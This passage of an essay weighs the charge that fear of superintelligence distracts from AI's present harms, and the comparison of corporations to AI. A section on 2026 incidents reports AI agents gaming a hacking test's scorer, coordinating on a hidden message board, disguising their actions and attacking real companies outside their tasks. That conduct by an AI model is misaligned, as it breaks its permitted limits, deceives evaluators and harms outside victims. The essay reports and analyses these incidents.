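The two authors asked governments, foundations and companies to spend much more on work of this kind. Their case is good, and would be just as good without its references to superintelligence. They called all three existing responses valuable, including thought experiments, and did not estimate how much research the fear of superintelligence had displaced.

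Maciej Cegłowski's talk in Zagreb at the end of the same month, published on Idle Words, begins in 1945, when physicists preparing the first atomic test wondered whether it might set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, and nobody had ever made anything as hot as the fireball would be. The physicists calculated that the margin of safety was satisfactory and went ahead. They could trust the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well.

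Cegłowski then set out Bostrom's premises and attacked them, mostly using comic examples to make serious objections. He doubted that greater intelligence brings control over others, since Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats, and the Australian army lost a war against emus in the 1930s. He doubted that it brings ambition, since the most intelligent person he had ever met lay around playing video games. He also doubted that one mind can do much alone. A group of Intel's best chip designers stranded on a desert island, he argued, would need centuries to make a chip, because human ability is spread across a whole civilization.

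The rest of the talk was about how believing in superintelligence affects people. Bostrom counts the trillions of lives a good future might contain, and Cegłowski thought that anybody who multiplied such numbers by tiny probabilities would find it irrational to work on poverty, malaria or war. He recalled that people under communism had heard the same excuse for why nothing worked, which was that the world had to be fixed before everyday life could improve. He argued that believers also add to present harms. Since AI was improving mainly through more data, anybody eager to reach superintelligence had a reason to collect as much as possible, and to put microphones in people's homes.

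At the end, he returned to the bomb, imagining physicists so focused on the risk to the atmosphere that they forgot they were also making nuclear weapons. The urgent questions about machine learning, he argued, were how people could use it to exploit others, how they might carelessly build immoral behaviour into it, and how it changed relations of power. He therefore complained that distracted people were in charge of a system of social control, and said that some of them were imitating the AI they feared or hoped to take over the world before it could.

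The comparison with the bomb also helps the books' defenders. The physicists were right to check whether they were about to burn the atmosphere, and the check did not keep them from the rest of their work. Once they had the answer, they could stop worrying. Cegłowski compared the science of mind to alchemy, which implies that nobody could do the equivalent calculation for AI and settle the question. The bomb's makers also knew what they had made but had no say in its use. Leo Szilard and dozens of other scientists on the project petitioned against using it on Japan without first offering terms, and the petition had no effect. This suggests that engineers who thought harder about surveillance might not have been able to prevent it either.

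### The first replies

In January 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, posted *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* on its website. The response addresses twenty-two of his points but spends only a few sentences on distraction. MIRI argues that attention to one kind of danger will probably draw attention to related ones. It adds that the dangers of very capable AI look harder to deal with than those of present systems, so work on them needs to begin sooner. In its view, starting late would do great harm if these dangers are hard to avert, and the world would lose little by starting early even if they turn out to be easy.

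The argument about lead time holds only if the people and money would not have done more good elsewhere, and the critics think they would have. MIRI has a better answer about data, which is that believing superintelligence will one day exist gives nobody a new reason to collect data unethically. Companies that sell advertising already had plenty of commercial reasons to record what people do.

A more direct reply came from the science writer Robert Hart in May 2017. In Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*, Hart accepted that distraction was a legitimate worry, but pointed out that the critics had appealed to intuition and offered no evidence. He thought Bostrom had more likely had the opposite effect. His example was the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, which studied present problems as well as distant ones. It had started with $13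 million, secured largely through the work of its sister organization, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. People worried about existential risk had therefore helped to raise the money that paid two of their critics, Stephen Cave, the new centre's director, and Kanta Dihal. One centre cannot show what happened to research as a whole, but its funding is evidence against the charge of distraction.

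In a chapter of *Human Compatible* on the debate over AI risk, Russell called it "deflection" when people accepted that the risk was real but still recommended doing nothing about it, for instance because something else mattered more. The term fits an AI company that answers every question about safety by talking about cancer treatment. It fits Crawford less well, because she wanted governments and foundations to do much more about AI than they were doing.

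These replies don't address the plausible concern that the books might distract because they tell good stories. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 study, an interviewee from the arts and humanities remarked that Tegmark's and Bostrom's books contain wonderful stories, which make machine takeover easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. If editors and conference organisers choose subjects partly for their drama, they could give superintelligence space at the expense of duller topics, such as a hospital's admission records, even when nobody thinks it more important.

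### What the survey experiments found

Nobody tested the charge systematically until 2024, when the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. They published the results in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They randomly assigned people to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate dangers, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

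The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years, and how great their impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts the public from immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, participants who read about extinction should have given those harms lower ratings.

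| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of reading about existential risk | P-value, adjusted for the number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
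| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had none, and researchers usually treat anything under 0.05 as significant. Only one of the seven results is significant. In the first study, reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harm, which goes against the charge of distraction. The headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe, as intended, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale in both the first and third studies.

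The best evidence for distraction is the result for impact in the second study. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the result narrowly missed significance after adjustment. In the third study the effect was slightly positive. That study deserves more weight because Hoes and Gilardi had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement, whereas earlier participants had rated only one of each kind. They found no consistent sign of distraction, but the title of their paper claims more than their data support. The two studies point in opposite directions on impact, so a small effect on that measure is hard to rule out. Hoes was more cautious in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

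The design also leaves out much of what the critics had in mind. Participants read a few headlines once and answered immediately, whereas Crawford was writing about years of coverage and conferences. More importantly, the control group read nothing, so the experiment could not measure what readers miss when a newspaper runs a story about extinction in place of another, such as one about an algorithm that helps a court decide who goes to prison. Reading about extinction could leave people as worried about bias as before, even if it replaced an article that would have taught them something about it. To measure that loss, researchers would have to compare readers of the two stories and find out how often editors choose between them.

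In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot picture themselves in the story. They also argue that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, the books are unlikely to have distracted many citizens from present abuses, though campaigners who focused on extinction may have wasted their time.

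Crawford and Calo wrote mainly about researchers, not public opinion, and addressed their remedy to funders. A survey review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), similarly takes the Zurich experiments as evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise, and the agendas of institutions and regulators. A survey respondent can express concern about several subjects, but a foundation with two grants to give, or a parliamentary committee with time for one inquiry, has to choose between them.

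### Money and legislation

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by a group of philosophers and social scientists (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), reconstructs the version of the charge that spread in 2023, after ChatGPT made AI a subject of general conversation, and examines it more fully than any other work. A *Nature* editorial that year urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday tomorrow when AI posed risks today. It complained that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an essay disputing the editorial). Uuk has a stake in the answer because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded and which campaigns on these risks.

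One paper reconstructs the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from real harms. According to the argument, such talk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, allows companies to frame discussion around the future, and leads politicians to write laws about systems that don't exist yet. The paper examines whether each effect occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether the effect, if real, would distract anybody.

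Swoboda and colleagues are most convincing when they question whether fear of extinction caused the rise in AI investment and the influence of technology executives. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does, and probably explains much of the fear too. Executives in tobacco and energy also dominated debates about their industries, usually by playing risks down, so technology executives hardly needed Bostrom's arguments to dominate theirs. The reply about corporate framing is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2024 complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, which alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety. They infer that the company wanted less talk of every kind of risk, but a company can suppress warnings about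 its current products and still welcome discussion of the far future.

They cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs as well as larger dangers. Neither politician seems to have been distracted from present problems. Newsom said the bill he vetoed overlooked smaller, specialized models, which could be just as disruptive, and that it might burden the state's AI companies and hold back innovation. Crawford could have made the first objection. The second was about protecting an industry, and companies that want to grow can defeat a bill about police software as easily as one about superintelligence.

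Funders also continued to support work on present harms. In August 2023, shortly after the burst of publicity about extinction, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The foundation's 2021 grant to the league was $570,000 over five years. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million to efforts focused on AI's current harms.

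These figures would satisfy a critic who had predicted that money for present harms would dry up, but they do not show whether it would have grown faster if nobody had mentioned superintelligence. Interest in all AI topics grew after 2022, so both causes could gain even if one drew some support away from the other. The source of the money also matters. A donor drawn in by Bostrom's argument might have given nothing to research on biased sentencing had Bostrom never written, in which case the fear of superintelligence took no money from that research. A university department that hired a specialist in one subject and turned away a specialist in the other did make the trade that critics describe. Nearly all of this evidence comes from 2023 and 2024. For the years when the four books came out, both sides rely mostly on Crawford's reference to unspecified millions and Hart's example of one Cambridge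 centre.

The best example of an institution making such a choice is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with matters related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues answer that international meetings naturally focus on global dangers, much as climate summits discuss warming more than local air pollution. This is a reasonable defense of the agenda, but a summit also gives prestige to the topics it covers and takes up time that ministers and officials could spend on other problems.

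According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The issues listed were cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. All of these are crimes or hostile acts that a government might use AI to fight, and the list does not mention a government's own use of AI against its citizens. A legislature can therefore set aside superintelligence without addressing the abuses of power that worried Cegłowski.

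Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible, even if the charge is largely unsupported. Someone concerned with present harm might want developers to remove racist and abusive material from training data, while someone concerned with extinction might think this would not reduce that risk and prefer to spend the effort elsewhere. The two causes would then compete for the same engineers, and which should have them depends on the third premise of the charge.

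### Which harm should come first?

The critics pointed to documented harms. Crawford and Calo cited an investigation by ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, into software that judges used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. The software was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as likely to reoffend as it was to wrongly flag white defendants. Keeping someone in jail because of such a mistake is a definite harm, whereas superintelligence had not yet harmed anyone.

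Certainty is only part of the comparison. Cegłowski was right to distrust conclusions that depend on multiplying a minute probability by trillions of imaginary lives, but the case for concern does not need the trillions. About eight billion people are alive now. Suppose the chance that AI kills them all is one in ten thousand, a thousandth of the one in ten that Ord gives for existential catastrophe from unaligned AI. Then

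8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 800,000 expected deaths,

without counting anybody yet unborn. A critic who accepts this way of reckoning has to put the probability much lower still, or show that present AI does harm on a comparable scale.

The number of lives a research programme can be expected to save depends on how much of the danger it removes. If it removes one percent, it saves 8,000 of the 800,000 lives in expectation, and if it has no effect, it saves none. This uncertainty gave the critics of 2016 their best argument. People could measure the bias in sentencing software, challenge its use in court and stop using it, but nobody could say whether a paper on the goals of hypothetical machines reduced the risk at all. MIRI thought useful technical work was already possible, for instance on designing AI systems to pursue limited tasks, but it could not show how much such work would lower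 the danger.

Another response is to deny that the two kinds of harm compete. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage done by existing AI is harmful now and can also make other existential risks worse. On this view, a society that can't agree on basic facts or doesn't trust its institutions would be less able to deal with a pandemic or a dangerous machine. The paper is presented as only a first step and doesn't estimate how likely these effects are. Its argument also creates a problem for Crawford's side. Anyone who defends work on police bias because it might lower the chance of extinction has agreed to judge it by that standard, and will have little to say in defense of work on the many injustices that could never lead to extinction.

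### The AI break-ins of 2026

Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", meaning that it was fun to think about and completely untestable with the technology of the time. MIRI admitted that the difficulty of testing predictions was a huge problem. It answered that researchers should state their ideas precisely enough for others to find the mistakes. It also argued that some subjects have to rely more on theory because a failed test would do so much harm, as in aircraft design, where it could kill the test pilot.

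Cegłowski's claim was fair in 2016 but is no longer true. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation and break into a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw the agent had to exploit did not allow a break-in. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did.

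Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They noticed they could leave traces for one another in a shared store of software packages, and turned it into a message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Within hours they worked out how to produce any flag without earning it. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would read the record of their work to see how they had got the flag, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to falsify the record. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that might ruin their own results but would give the rest useful information. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly, it seems, to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in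 anyway. In about 7 percent of the records METR examined, agents had managed to disguise some of their actions, always on a small scale.

Anthropic (2026) reported four incidents of its own that September. An outside partner had built hacking exercises for its Claude models and told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records.

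Anthropic then experimented on the behaviour, which Cegłowski had thought impossible. Its researchers returned to particular moments in the records, changed the evidence available to the model, and reran it from there. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When the researchers made it clearer that the targets were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved in much the same way, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when it found clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time in a simulated version of its case, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

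Cegłowski had thought that a machine without a body would need to talk people into doing things for it, and MIRI had replied that an internet connection is enough. Mythos 5 found a disposable email provider, registered an account and published its package without persuading anybody, although it failed to get a phone number. Cegłowski had also stressed that ability is spread across a civilization. The agents on OpenAI's message board reproduced a little of that division of labour within days, and METR found that they reached milestones none could have reached alone. His example of the idle roommate fits poorly with systems that kept working on a task for ten hours or more. But a misconfigured connection supports his doubt that an industry unable to build a secure webcam could keep a dangerous machine under control.

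The incidents fall well short of the catastrophe described in the books. Anthropic found that its models pursued only the exercises they had been given, did not coordinate with other agents and made no attempt to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents did coordinate and tried to hide what they were doing, but METR traced their conduct to the pursuit of a passing score. This resembles the instrumental convergence thesis on a small scale, since agents with a trivial goal sought passwords and influence over their judges because these were useful. None of the agents tried to take over anything beyond a test, and nobody has yet run an experiment on a superintelligent machine.

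Break-ins by disobedient AI agents weaken the third premise of the distraction charge. The companies whose systems were broken into have suffered a present harm, and researchers can now check their explanations of why agents disobey against what agents do. Someone who prioritized Chicago's police algorithm in 2016 because it was real and superintelligence was not would need a different reason today. But the break-ins do not make the algorithm less harmful, and they do not help a city council decide whether to buy such an algorithm.

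These incidents also fit the critics' view of where responsibility lies. OpenAI and Anthropic built the models, arranged or commissioned the tests and failed to isolate them, and outsiders suffered the damage. Cegłowski's closing list of urgent questions included people who carelessly build bad behaviour into automated systems. Crawford and Calo had warned that companies were relatively free to try out AI on the public without sustained research into the effects. Ten years later, OpenAI invited the investigators of the attack on Hugging Face, supplied the records they worked from, and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR took no payment, stands by its conclusions, and judged that OpenAI had withheld nothing important to those conclusions beyond what the report noted. But it acknowledged that, while drafting, it had considered the risk that too harsh a report would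 discourage AI companies from letting investigators in again.

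## The argument that corporations are what the books really describe

Crawford and Cegłowski treated superintelligence and corporate power as competing public concerns. In December 2017, the science fiction writers Ted Chiang and Charles Stross argued that these are nearly the same subject, because a company pursuing profit already behaves much like the machine in Bostrom's book. Benjamin Lee later repeated the comparison in *The Singularity Prophets*. It can lead to the conclusion that fear of superintelligence is mere projection, in which technologists mistake their own behavior for an outside danger. It can also lead to the quite different conclusion that people already live among powerful systems with bad goals and ought to govern those first.

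### Chiang's strawberries and Stross's slow AIs

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries, keeps redesigning itself to pick more, and eventually destroys civilization to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that most people find this absurd, but that many technologists take it seriously because they are used to companies that operate this way. Start-ups, he argued, hope to grow exponentially, destroy their competitors and achieve a monopoly, whatever the damage to anybody else. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, for instance, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

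Chiang's argument centers on insight, which in psychology means a person's ability to recognize their own condition. He used to find it odd that an AI could solve problems beyond any human yet never step back and ask whether its current plan was a good one, as most adults have done. Then he realized that corporations don't do this either. The people who run them are presumably capable of insight, but capitalism does not reward them for using it. Society therefore relies on governments to restrain companies from outside, and he thought the internet was almost unregulated.

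Chiang also considered and rejected the theory that technology companies spread the fear of AI on purpose, to distract people from what they do with users' data. If that were true, he argued, Mark Zuckerberg should have been giving the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was rather complacent about AI. Chiang thought the fear was sincere but came from an inability to see moderation as a virtue, and that Silicon Valley had unconsciously created "a devil in their own image".

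Stross (2017) made the argument in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a keynote speech to the Chaos Communication Congress, a gathering of hackers in Leipzig. He called corporations very old, very slow AIs, and dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year a British law set up a public register of companies. A company is artificial, the law treats it as a person, and it has goals. It can replace any of its employees, including the chief executive, much as a body replaces its cells. Stross saw little sign that humanlike, self-directed AI was coming soon. He wanted to use the history of companies to predict how the new software would behave and how well governments would control it, more than to explain away other people's fears.

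### The firm and the paperclip maximizer

How much weight the comparison can bear depends on its details.

| | Paperclip maximizer | Profit-maximizing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One fixed goal, of which it never has enough | Profit, mixed with a declared business, expansion and the wishes of whoever is in charge |
| Speed | The speed of electronics | The speed of meetings, hiring and construction |
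| Copying itself | Copies its code onto any hardware it can get | Opens branches and buys rivals, and has to staff them |
| Human staff | May hire or deceive people at first, and later needs none | Depends on people, who can refuse, leak or resign |
| Law and shutdown | Resists both, and may be strong enough to succeed | Exists by law, which can fine, split or dissolve it; resists by lobbying and sometimes bribery |

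The critics differ about the firm's goal. For Chiang it is growth and market share. Stross thinks a company starts with some other aim, such as making beer or selling life insurance, and needs revenue to survive long enough to pursue it. Both kinds of company do resemble the AI the books describe. Chiang's illustrates the orthogonality thesis, because it uses great ability for a crude end. Stross's illustrates instrumental convergence, a term he uses himself, because the brewer and the insurer have different aims but must both bring in money or be taken over by a competitor.

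The goals differ at the point where Musk's story turns deadly. Suppose a firm sells q baskets of strawberries at a price p(q), which falls as it sells more, and that growing them costs c(q). Then

profit = q × p(q) − c(q),

and the firm stops planting once another basket would add more to its costs than to its takings. Musk's machine maximizes q itself, so it has no reason to stop while there is land left. The firm also needs customers, and human extinction would be very bad for business. What the firm shares with the machine is indifference to anything its goal leaves out. If its fields poison a river and nobody makes it pay, the damage does not appear in c(q).

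Companies often move faster than the law, though more slowly than computers. Stross's example was the European rule that websites must warn visitors about tracking cookies, which would have been a good idea in 1993 but did not appear until 2011. Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, had observed that the web went through about five years' worth of change every year, and by that measure the rule was 90 years late. A machine could widen the gap enormously. In its reply to Cegłowski, MIRI imagined a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years, for a total of 100,000 visits. Britain's National Health Service handles about that many in 3.6 hours, so a program trained on one year of the service's data would have the equivalent of some 50,000 years of medical experience.

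MIRI also pointed out that a digital system can expand by copying code, without recruiting anybody, and that whatever one copy learns can quickly pass to the rest. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents for a single hacking test in July 2026, more than most companies ever employ.

For anyone worried about human power, the most important difference between a company and a paperclip maximizer is that a company has employees who can refuse orders, as a president's soldiers and clerks can. That difference is shrinking. Stross noted that companies relied entirely on human employees for their first century and a half but were now automating quickly. A company that hands its work to AI agents also gains some of the maximizer's speed and ability to copy itself.

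The law can also dissolve a company. Stross noted that the typical lifespan of a firm in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20 by 2017. He attributed the change largely to takeovers, and a firm that buys another goes on seeking profit with what it has bought, so the figures are weak evidence that companies are easy to get rid of. He likened the paperclip maximizer to the whole group of industries that sell cars, fuel, roads and accident insurance, rather than to the car industry alone. Together, these industries killed about 1.25 million people a year as a side effect. No court could dissolve them all, though governments can regulate them.

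### Is the fear a projection?

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, a January 2018 post on Slate Star Codex. He thought the comparison itself was a good one. Evolution optimizes for reproduction, capitalism for money and politics for electability, and a superintelligence would be another non-human optimizer. People at Facebook know that offline friendships matter, but the company has no incentive to act on this knowledge. A superintelligence might likewise understand what people value without caring about it.

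Alexander objected to using the resemblance between corporations and the AI in these books as evidence that the AI is unreal. People call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, but nobody concludes from this that astronomers are wrong about black holes. A fusion power plant would resemble a star because the two work in a similar way, but that resemblance is no reason to think nobody will ever build one.

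Alexander also distrusted the diagnosis of projection. In his practice he is very reluctant to call a patient's fear a projection, because amateurs who do so tend to dismiss real dangers. A woman who says her husband hates their children may be right. Resemblances between a fear and the people who hold it are also easy to find. As a joke, he explained black holes as a projection by superstar physicists, whose departments suck up the resources that should go to the humanities.

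Alexander then disputed Chiang's history. The theory came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who Alexander thought was living in Chicago at the time. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the philosopher David Chalmers endorsed it before Silicon Valley's tycoons did. This refutes the claim that the tycoons invented the idea, but it is less effective against Chiang, who had asked why technologists find the idea convincing. They might have borrowed it from a philosopher and still believed it for the reason Chiang gave.

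Chiang's own essay contains evidence against the idea that ruthless businessmen fear AI because they project their ruthlessness onto machines. One of his main examples of a company without restraint is Facebook, which once had the motto "Move fast and break things". If he were right about projection, Zuckerberg should be among the most frightened, yet Chiang calls him complacent. Even a correct explanation of the businessmen's fear wouldn't settle whether the danger is real. People who have watched a company pursue a single goal despite whatever was in its way may worry more than others because they are quicker to see what a machine with a single goal might do.

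The comparison even lends the fear some support. Chiang had doubted that anything so clever could be so oblivious, but by his own account corporations are both. If an organization can pursue a goal without insight even though all its members are capable of insight, a machine with no such members could presumably do the same. Eleven months earlier, MIRI had also used the example of a corporation, in reply to Cegłowski's claim that complex minds are likely to have complex motives. It pointed out that a company's simple goal of maximizing its net present value leads to very complicated planning.

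Several readers told Alexander, in the comments below his post, that he had missed the point. They said Chiang was arguing that capitalism is dangerous for the kinds of reasons that billionaires think AI is dangerous. That argument has no bearing on whether AI is safe. This reading fits most of the essay and what Chiang told the journalist Ezra Klein in 2021. In a passage quoted in *Ted Chiang*, a blog post about the interview, he said that most fears of technology are really fears of "how capitalism will use technology against us". A person with that fear is worried about what somebody else will do with the machine, and isn't projecting anything onto it.

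However, the readers were too generous to the 2017 essay. Chiang wrote in it that the doomsayers' sincerity does not mean the threat is real, and he gave reasons for not worrying. He argued that superintelligence was so poorly defined that one could imagine it in almost any form, such as a mathematician who spends all its time proving theorems. He also argued that the methods behind AlphaGo Zero, a program that had taught itself to play Go better than anyone, were no use for physical tasks such as cooking scrambled eggs. Alexander therefore did not invent the conclusion he attacked, but he was wrong to suggest in his own comments that Chiang had offered no direct argument for it. The point about eggs was weak even then, and the AI agents that broke into companies in 2026 did not need physical skills to do it.

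### Do believers imitate the machine?

Cegłowski had proposed a different link between the believers and the machine a year before Chiang. In Idle Words he gave the name "AI cosplay" to what he considered the most harmful social effect of anxiety about AI. People who are convinced that superintelligence is coming, he argued, begin to act as they imagine it would. Bostrom lists six things an AI would have to master to take over the world:

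- increasing its own intelligence
- strategy
- social manipulation
- hacking
- technology research
- economic productivity

To Cegłowski, believers in Silicon Valley seemed to be working through the same list. His favourite example was Sam Altman, then head of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. According to Cegłowski, Altman had assigned teams to reinvent cities and was working behind the scenes to swing the 2016 election. Cegłowski had also seen members of the rationalist community, a movement devoted to clear reasoning, call people they thought ineffective "non-player characters", the term for video game figures that no player controls. He thought the believers' own behaviour shaped the AI they imagined, and compared them to children in a tent who take their own shadows for a monster. But he thought the imagined AI also shaped how they behaved.

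The list is poor evidence of imitation, because almost any ambitious organization needs the same abilities. A government with no interest in superintelligence still wants strategists, researchers, persuasive ministers, a productive economy and probably some hackers. To show that the belief makes a difference, Cegłowski would have had to find that people became more manipulative after adopting it, or that believers are more manipulative than equally rich and ambitious people who had never considered it. MIRI shared his dislike of treating people as pawns, but saw no clear sign that people interested in alignment do it more than other programmers, engineers or mathematicians.

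MIRI added that the believers' character has little bearing on how much research is worth doing, just as Leo Szilard's temperament has little bearing on how much to spend on nuclear security. This is a good reply if the question is whether the danger is real. But temperament matters a great deal in deciding who should run a reactor, and Cegłowski was complaining about people who ran an industry. Someone who expects a machine to take over the world, and feels entitled to take it over first, could be dangerous even if no such machine is coming. Cegłowski's evidence for such people was one named investor and a piece of slang, which is enough to justify watching them but not to show that the belief made them that way.

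### What Russell and Bostrom made of the comparison

Russell has made the comparison himself at least twice. In the AI Podcast episode *Stuart Russell*, he mentioned the argument that AI systems have already taken over the world and "they're called corporations". He described companies as algorithmic machines that happen to use people as components for now. He said they optimize quarterly profit and are primarily responsible for humanity's failure to tackle climate change. In a Financial Times interview reprinted by the NZ Herald, he suggested thinking of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system with the fixed objective of maximizing profit, and said it had won.

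Russell does not conclude from this that the machines are imaginary. He sees the company as an older case of the fixed-objective mistake that he wants AI researchers to stop making. The comparison comes easily to him because his field's central concept, the agent, is so broad. *If We Succeed* (Russell 2022) defines an agent as anything that perceives and acts, and lists corporations and nations as examples alongside robots and thermostats.

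This leaves some people out, as does his account of present-day harms. Millions of customers who wanted cheap energy helped the fossil fuel industry, and its owners and managers grew rich. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) likewise blames a resurgence of fascism on social media software that changes its users to make their clicks easier to predict, and calls it the work of a few lines of code with "a helping hand from some humans". On the podcast he was more direct about governments, which he said people with objectives of their own tend to take over.

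Bostrom defines superintelligence by ability alone, so his definition does not cover whether a company's goals are good, which is what troubled Chiang. In *Superintelligence* he distinguishes three forms, based on speed, on quality, or on many minds working together. As AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* explains, companies come closest to the last of these, which he calls collective superintelligence. But his definition, quoted on the EA Forum, requires a system whose performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". No existing company qualifies, because each is itself a current cognitive system and cannot outstrip itself.

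### Governing companies first

The case for governing companies requires only that companies pursuing profit do serious harm that costs them nothing, and that the present rules let them. It does not depend on anybody's psychology. Chiang was most concerned about Google, Facebook and Amazon, which dominated their markets but did not raise prices for consumers, and so did not meet the usual test for a harmful monopoly. He found it ironic that people wanted to align the goals of future machines with human goals when nobody had done this for the goals of Facebook or Amazon.

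Alexander's reply does not address this argument, and he grants much of it when he describes capitalism as an optimizer that ignores most of what people value. A reader who accepts all of *Superintelligence* can agree with Chiang about monopolies, and has an additional reason to care about them. As a commenter on Slate Star Codex pointed out, the most likely builders of a superintelligence are companies whose main aim is money, so a society that restrained them might also get a less dangerous machine.

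Another commenter thought singling out corporations took a lot of motivated reasoning. This objection is a reason to extend the argument to governments. An armed police force whose budget depends on the number of arrests can be as indifferent to innocent people as a company is to a river.

Chiang does not give enough support for the claim that companies should come *first*. Governments can regulate companies and fund research on machines at the same time, and the two tasks call for different tools. A carbon tax adds the cost of pollution to a company's costs, c(q), so the company behaves better while still pursuing only profit. The tax would have no effect on a machine that could take what it needed without paying. Stross expected existing law to work even less well against true AIs than against companies. Governments may therefore learn less about controlling a superintelligence from regulating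 companies than the similarity suggests, though a government that cannot control its companies has little chance of controlling one.

Stross had evidence that regulation can work. Brakes on all four wheels were an optional extra on cars in the 1930s, seat belts were not standard in the 1950s, and cars had no crumple zones in the 1970s. Laws changed that, even though the companies went on pursuing profit. He also explained how regulation fails. A government regulating a complicated technology has to hire people who understand it, and most of them come from the industry and may make life easier for their former colleagues. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty in hiring.

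Critics could fairly say that the four books offered few remedies for corporate power, but Chiang and Stross offered hardly any more. Chiang argued that capitalism erodes insight, then ended by asking companies to develop insight and rethink how they practise capitalism. Stross told his audience that he did not know how to regulate new technologies. Their comparison of companies to paperclip maximizers does suggest one modest rule. A company differs from a paperclip maximizer mainly in having human staff, who can refuse orders, so governments could require companies to keep people in the positions where a refusal would matter most, even when an AI could do the work more cheaply.

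## The argument from who wrote, funded and promoted the books

Chiang explained the fear of superintelligence by the companies that technologists know. Other critics explained it by the technologists' own race, sex, wealth and employers. This is the debunking charge in its most common form, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. The people who wrote, funded and promoted the books are mostly well-off white men, many of them close to the technology industry.
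2. AI's present harms seldom reach such people, and some of them profit from the systems that do the harm.
3. Their position is enough to explain why they worry about superintelligence instead.
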